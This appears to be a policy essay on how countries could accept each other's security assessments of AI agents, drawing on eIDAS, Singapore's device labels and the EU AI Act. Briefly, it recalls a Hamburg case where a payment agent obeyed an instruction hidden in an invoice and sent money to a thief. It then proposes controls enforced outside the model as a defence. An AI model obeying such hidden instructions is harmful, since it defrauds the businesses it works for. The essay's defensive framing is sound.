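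Website security provides a precedent. In 2015, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC, China's internet registry, after a company to which CNNIC had given signing powers created unauthorised certificates for Google's domains. CNNIC's new certificates followed the standard international format and browsers could read them, but Google and Mozilla rejected them because they no longer trusted how CNNIC supervised the signing powers it gave to others.

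### How Europe made national identities count abroad

The European Union has solved a version of this problem for people and companies. Under its eIDAS regulation of 2014, a Hamburg resident can use a German electronic identity card to log in to public services in other member states. Countries kept their own cards and issuers. Software nodes translate between the national systems and pass on a small set of data, which for a person includes name, date of birth and a unique identifier.

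The nodes rely on rules for recognising foreign identities. A government first notifies the European Commission of its identity scheme, and experts from other member states can examine it. The scheme gets an assurance level of low, substantial or high, based on factors such as how the issuer checks a person's identity and how hard the credential is to copy. Once the Commission has listed the scheme, public bodies in other member states have a year to start accepting it for services that require a substantial or high level, as long as the foreign identity's level is at least as high as the one the service requires.

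If a security breach makes a scheme unreliable, the regulation requires the country that notified it to suspend or revoke the affected cross-border logins and tell the other countries. That country can be liable for damage if it neglected its duties. A public office in Tallinn therefore doesn't need to investigate the German card, and it knows who is responsible if something goes wrong.

This puts European electronic identities at level 4 (accepted results) on the four-level scale, because the law requires public bodies in one country to rely on identity checks made by another. The United States and China are far from that level on agent identity. Neither appears to have published even a table matching the Chinese standards to OAuth or NIST's work, which would be level 2.

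The European model would need changes to work for agents. A person keeps the same identity for life, but the invoice firm can replace its agent's model, tools and instructions in an afternoon. Governments would have to agree whether the agent keeps its identity after that. NIST was still asking for advice on this question in February. Governments would also need assurance levels for the link between agent and owner, not just for the owner. And eIDAS relies on common EU law and a court that can settle disputes between members. The United States and China share no comparable law or court, and eIDAS doesn't require member states to accept an identity scheme from Singapore.

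The invoice firm can avoid much of this in Germany by having its customer vouch for the agent. The Hamburg company already has an account, a contract and verified signatories at the Frankfurt bank. If the bank's systems allow it, the company could register the agent as its delegate, with a payment limit and a key it can cancel. The bank would then rely on a customer it knows, under German law, and wouldn't have to assess an identity server in Singapore.

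## Legal acceptance of another country's assessment: device security labels and the EU AI Act

Countries that share neither laws nor a court can still accept each other's assessments. Singapore labels internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks, with security ratings, and Germany, South Korea, Britain and Japan recognise these labels to some extent. The EU AI Act also provides for foreign assessors, but this could apply to few AI agents, because most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own products.

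### Singapore's device labels and who accepts them

Singapore's labels have one to four asterisks, and each level adds a check, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*. At Level 1, the maker must avoid common mistakes, such as shipping every camera with the same password. At Level 2, the device must meet all the mandatory provisions of ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for consumer devices. At Level 3, an outside laboratory scans the software for malware and known critical flaws. At Level 4, a laboratory also tries to break into the device.

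Singapore's device security labelling scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reported that it had labelled more than 800 products by October 2025 (*Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*, 2025).

Singapore's first recognition agreement was with Finland (Koh, *Speech by Mr David Koh, Commissioner of Cybersecurity*, 2021). It signed one with Germany a year later (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore and Germany Sign Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels*, 2022). The table combines the agency's announcements with the levels in its *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*.

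| Partner | Signed | Status | What Singapore accepts | Which Singapore labels the partner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 6 October 2021 | Ended 1 August 2025 | Finnish label, as Level 3 | Level 3 and above |
| Germany | 20 October 2022, renewed 16 October 2024 | In effect | IT Security Label, as Level 2 | Level 2 and above |
| South Korea | 16 October 2024 | In effect since 1 January 2025 | Certificate at Basic level or above, as Level 3 | Level 3 and above, as Basic |
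| United Kingdom | 22 October 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Compliance with UK law, through a simplified application for Level 1 | Any level |
| Japan | 18 March 2026 | In effect since 1 June 2026 | STAR-1 label, through a simplified application for Level 1 | Any level, through a simplified application for STAR-1 |

The countries probably accept different levels because they expect different amounts of outside testing. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) notes that South Korea requires laboratory tests for all of its own certificates. South Korea accepts Singapore labels only from Level 3 up, the first level that involves a laboratory. Germany accepts Level 2, for which the maker declares that its device meets the standard. Germany's own label also relies on a maker's declaration, which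 a federal office checks for plausibility.

### How a maker turns one label into another

Suppose a Singapore company has earned Level 3 for a smart camera. It can apply to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for the German label, and the office will treat the technical requirements as met. It can do the same with the Korea Internet & Security Agency for a Basic certificate.

In Britain, the company doesn't need another label. British law sets three security requirements for connected devices, covering passwords, reporting flaws and how long updates will last, and normally also requires a statement of compliance. Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), as amended, a manufacturer whose device has an unexpired Singapore label counts as having met the three requirements. The label also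 replaces the statement of compliance, as a minister explained to Parliament in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025)).

The British regulations refer to version 1.4 of Singapore's scheme, from April 2025. Britain therefore accepted a text its officials could read, without committing to accept later versions. However, ministers may have to amend the regulations each time Singapore updates its scheme.

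A German company whose device has a German label can also apply for Singapore's label. It fills in a separate application form, which GoBusiness' *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT through Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* limits to devices that already have a recognised foreign label.

However, a maker can't chain these agreements. If a Korean company uses its Korean certificate to get a Singapore label, it can't use that label to get a German one. The rule is sensible because the German office agreed to rely on Singapore's assessments, and here Singapore would only be passing on Korea's.

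The Japanese agreement is the weakest of those still in effect. A company with a Singapore label has to send Japan extra evidence on nine of the requirements for the Japanese label, STAR-1. A company with a STAR-1 label has to send Singapore extra evidence on one provision, or on six if the device is a home gateway such as a Wi-Fi router. Both governments call this mutual recognition, but it works more like a mapping between the two sets of requirements that shows what the maker still has to prove.

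### What made recognition possible

All five agreements cover a narrow class of product. The German agreement lists cameras, televisions, toys, thermostats and similar devices, and officials would rarely disagree about whether a product belongs on that list. The British rules leave out medical devices, smart meters and electric car chargers, which have their own rules.

The countries also share a technical standard, EN 303 645. Singapore based its first two levels on it, and the British regulations accept compliance with its provisions. Nine countries, including Singapore, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Japan, have since launched a Global Cyber Security Labelling Initiative for devices that meet common standards (*UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers*).

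Comparable test bodies were a condition of the agreement with South Korea but not of the one with Germany, which starts at a level that requires no laboratory tests. The Japanese agreement also shows that two schemes can differ if manufacturers fill the gaps. All the agreements require a narrow product class and a named authority on each side. If someone finds a serious flaw in a labelled camera, for example, the German office knows which agency to contact in Singapore, and that agency can withdraw the label.

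On the four-level scale, these agreements reach level 4 (accepted results), and Britain's is the strongest because it is written into binding law. The German agreement only helps a maker get a voluntary German label, and the camera must still meet the EU's mandatory rules before anyone can sell it in Germany. The Singapore agency expects makers to save time and money on duplicate tests, which is plausible, but its total of 800 labelled products doesn't show how many got one label on the basis of another.

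Finland's agreement ended because Finland closed its labelling scheme on 31 July 2025. According to Traficom, the Finnish agency that ran the scheme, mandatory EU security requirements for wireless devices began to apply the next day. The two events may be connected, since a voluntary national label is less useful once the law requires much the same thing. A Singapore maker that had relied on the Finnish label lost that option after less than four years, for reasons unrelated to its product.

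### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes two ways for a system to become high-risk under the AI Act. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or access to essential services. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk.

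The 2026 amending regulation narrowed the second route. A system used only for convenience, automation or service efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules would therefore probably cover an agent that decides whether a lift is safe to run, but not one that only books its maintenance visits. The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's main product route. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules, and these requirements are due to apply by August 2028.

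A high-risk system doesn't necessarily need an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the procedures for the listed uses.

| Agent sold in Germany | Status under the Act | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a company's invoices | Not high-risk | Nobody |
| Sorts job applications | High-risk, listed use | The provider |
| Scores sole traders for credit | High-risk, listed use | The provider |
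| Identifies people remotely by their faces | High-risk, listed use (biometrics) | The provider or an outside body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Decides whether a lift is safe to run | High-risk, safety component | Whoever the EU's rules on lifts require |

The EU calls the outside assessor a notified body, a testing or certifying organisation that a member state has designated. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need one. Until the necessary harmonised standards exist, a provider of a biometric system must use a notified body.

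For regulated products, the product law determines whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. The amendments clarify that a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself create that requirement. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product after following harmonised standards, it can still do so, provided it also follows standards covering the AI requirements.

The amendments introduced a list of codes that show which kinds of AI system a notified body is competent to assess, and one code names "Agentic AI". But the technology codes are used together with the codes for biometrics and regulated products, so the new code doesn't create an official assessor for invoice agents. It's also unclear whether every agent belongs under this code, because it covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, and an agent built on a general-purpose model also seems to fit the code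 for generative AI.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, partly because member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The deadline for designating authorities passed in August 2025, but when FPF wrote its account of the amendments, only a limited number of countries had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

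A company that puts a recruitment agent on the EU market before 2 December 2027 also gets a grace period. It can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent might lose this protection quickly, since its maker may want to replace the underlying model within months. The amendments don't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change of design, and that uncertainty could lead a company to keep using an old and less safe model.

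### With self-assessment, there is no foreign certificate to accept

Suppose the invoice firm wants to sell a recruitment agent in Germany after the new rules apply. The firm would assess its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then sign a declaration that the agent complies. It could do most of this work in Singapore, though it would have to appoint a representative in the EU. No German laboratory would test the agent, so a recognition agreement between Singapore and the EU wouldn't save the firm a test.

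The firm could add an AI Verify report to its file as evidence. If the German authority later investigated the agent, it could read the report, but the Act wouldn't require it to accept the findings.

The firm can assess itself from abroad, which makes entering the EU market cheap and arguably removes the need for mutual recognition there. But a customer in Singapore or Seoul gains very little from the firm's declaration. If the German customer's sister company in Seoul wanted to buy the same agent, all the firm could show from its EU work would be its own statement that it had followed European rules.

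The device labels suggest a way around this. At Level 2, the maker also vouches for its own product, but Germany accepts the result because the Singapore agency issued the label and can revoke it. A public authority's backing may therefore matter more than a laboratory test. An EU authority could offer a voluntary label to providers that assess themselves, and foreign authorities could decide whether to accept it. The EU authority would have to actually check the provider's file, or the label would falsely reassure foreign buyers.

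Article 43 also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. If it did so for recruitment systems, a shortage of European assessors would be a good argument for admitting foreign ones.

### Article 39 accepts foreign assessors, not foreign rules

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body. The EU must have an agreement with the body's home country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A body that meets these conditions "may be authorised", but it has no right to authorisation.

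A Singapore laboratory authorised under Article 39 would test a lift agent against European requirements, just as the Northland laboratory in the kettle example tests kettles to Southland's standard. Britain went further with device labels by accepting a test against Singapore's own scheme as sufficient under British law. The EU allows a similar substitution between its own laws. Under the amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. No similar clause covers AI Verify or any other foreign framework.

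Under Recital 127 of the EU AI Act, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. The recital also indicates that an agreement has to cover this kind of assessment. The EU has agreements on conformity assessment with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, but not with Singapore. These agreements apply to specific product sectors, such as telecommunications equipment, and none appears to list AI systems.

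An existing agreement on medical devices probably does not cover AI inside such a device, even though the AI checks form part of the device's own assessment. These agreements usually name the laws they cover, so the two sides would probably have to add the AI Act. One side may not agree to such an update. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, the EU was in a wider dispute with Switzerland over their relationship and did not update their agreement. Swiss manufacturers lost their easier access to the EU market, although their devices and laboratories had not changed.

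No AI assessor currently appears able to use Article 39. Even if the EU signed an agreement with Singapore, the article would apply only to biometric systems and those regulated products that need an outside assessor, so it would not help with the firm's invoice agent or recruitment agent.

### What trade law requires

The recital refers to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which limits how far a country can use product rules to keep out foreign goods. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. This exception lets the EU argue that it can write its own quality management standard for the AI Act because the existing ISO standard has a different purpose.

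Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of other members' conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own. This duty falls short of general mutual recognition because it applies only if the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A German official who doubted a Singapore laboratory could first ask for proof of its competence, which accreditation would help to provide. Article 6.3 encourages, but does not require, members to negotiate recognition agreements when another member asks.

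The agreement is also limited to goods, and the invoice agent is probably a service because the firm runs it on a cloud server and sells access. The separate WTO agreement on services lets a country recognise foreign certifications of service suppliers but doesn't require it to. The claim under the rules on goods would be stronger for a household robot with an agent inside, which is a strange result if the two agents use the same model.

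Singapore's digital economy agreements mention AI. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020 and South Korea later joined, the parties "shall endeavour to promote" AI governance frameworks that support trusted and safe use. A party that tries and fails has therefore kept its promise. In the AI article, the parties also acknowledge the benefits of aligning these frameworks internationally. But the article doesn't require them to accept a foreign test, and a company couldn't use it to challenge a regulator that insisted on repeating one.

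Officials who want to negotiate recognition can still cite these clauses as a mandate, and the device labels show that Singapore's agencies can turn a general wish to cooperate into a list of products and levels. The legal force, however, came from the later, narrower texts, above all Britain's regulations.

### South Korea and Vietnam

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, companies that offer high-impact AI should try to have it checked or certified beforehand, and public bodies should give priority to certified products when they buy. The article on certification doesn't mention foreign certificates. A Korean ministry might therefore prefer a locally certified AI recruitment agent to an equally good one that had passed its tests in Singapore.

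Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and requires outside certification for some high-risk systems before use. A foreign certificate could replace that certification, whereas under the EU's self-assessment there is no outside certificate to replace. Vietnam's general law on technical standards provides for agreements to accept foreign assessment results, so Vietnam could probably accept a Singapore assessment of an AI system without new legislation. However, no agreement that covers AI systems appears to exist.

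### Would the same conditions work for agents?

Agents fail the first condition most clearly, because they are hard to confine to a narrow product class. A smart plug keeps the same function after it is tested, but the invoice firm could give its agent access to email and a web browser, and within days the agent might be negotiating discounts with suppliers. Officials in two countries would then have to agree on what the product was when a laboratory tested it and on when it had changed enough to count as a different product.

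Updates are a related problem that already exists for cameras, and British law requires camera makers to publish how long they will provide security updates. But a camera update usually fixes a flaw without changing what the camera does, while a new model could change how an agent responds to every invoice.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A recognition agreement for agents could adapt this rule by letting a firm list the changes it expects to make, such as minor model updates, and the tests it will run after each one. Firms would find it much harder to plan for changes to a rented model that the developer updates without notice.

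If a customer changes an agent's settings, for example by removing its payment limit, the agent is no longer the one the laboratory tested, which raises the question of who is responsible. Device labels have a simpler version of this problem, since the owner of a secure camera can choose a weak password. The label covers the camera as sold. A label for agents could also cover the agent as sold, as long as it stated which settings the customer must not change.

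The other conditions are also mostly unmet. Agents have no equivalent of EN 303 645, and the Singapore and Korean institutes can't yet reliably reproduce each other's scores. IMDA is the obvious authority in Singapore, but the United States has no agency that approves agents, so an American partner could offer a test report but would have no approval to exchange.

### Starting with payment agents

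One reply is that governments could begin with a narrow agreement instead of one on agents in general. It could cover agents that pay companies' invoices, up to a fixed amount and only to suppliers the customer has already approved. Singapore's labelling scheme began with Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs, because they were widely used and a security breach could do serious damage, and the agency added other devices later.

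The first level of such a label could cover only structural controls, such as a payment cap enforced outside the model and a bar on changing suppliers' bank details. In the Hamburg case, these controls would have stopped the transfer to the thief even though the model had followed the hidden instruction. Laboratories in two countries should get the same result when they test these controls, because a payment system either blocks a €6,000 transfer or doesn't. The controls would also stay in place when the firm changed the model.

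A higher level could include tests with forged invoices and other attacks on the agent itself. Scores on these tests would vary between laboratories and between models, so governments would need the common test protocol that the institutes haven't yet written. In the meantime, governments could recognise the first level, as Germany and South Korea recognise different levels of the device label.

Three objections to this plan are fair. A label for payment agents would leave out general-purpose assistants that can pay bills among many other tasks, and these may become more common than specialised products. A narrow label could also mislead customers into assuming that an agent that makes payments safely also handles their data well. And recognition would initially save the firm questionnaires and customers' audits rather than a government check.

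The plan would still be worth trying because it needs little agreement. Singapore and South Korea would be a good first pair, since they already recognise each other's device labels and have tested agents together twice. They could put the model's version on the label, require the firm to repeat the payment tests whenever it changes the model, and suspend the label if the firm doesn't repeat them. If that worked for a year or two, they could add a second kind of agent, perhaps one that books business travel.
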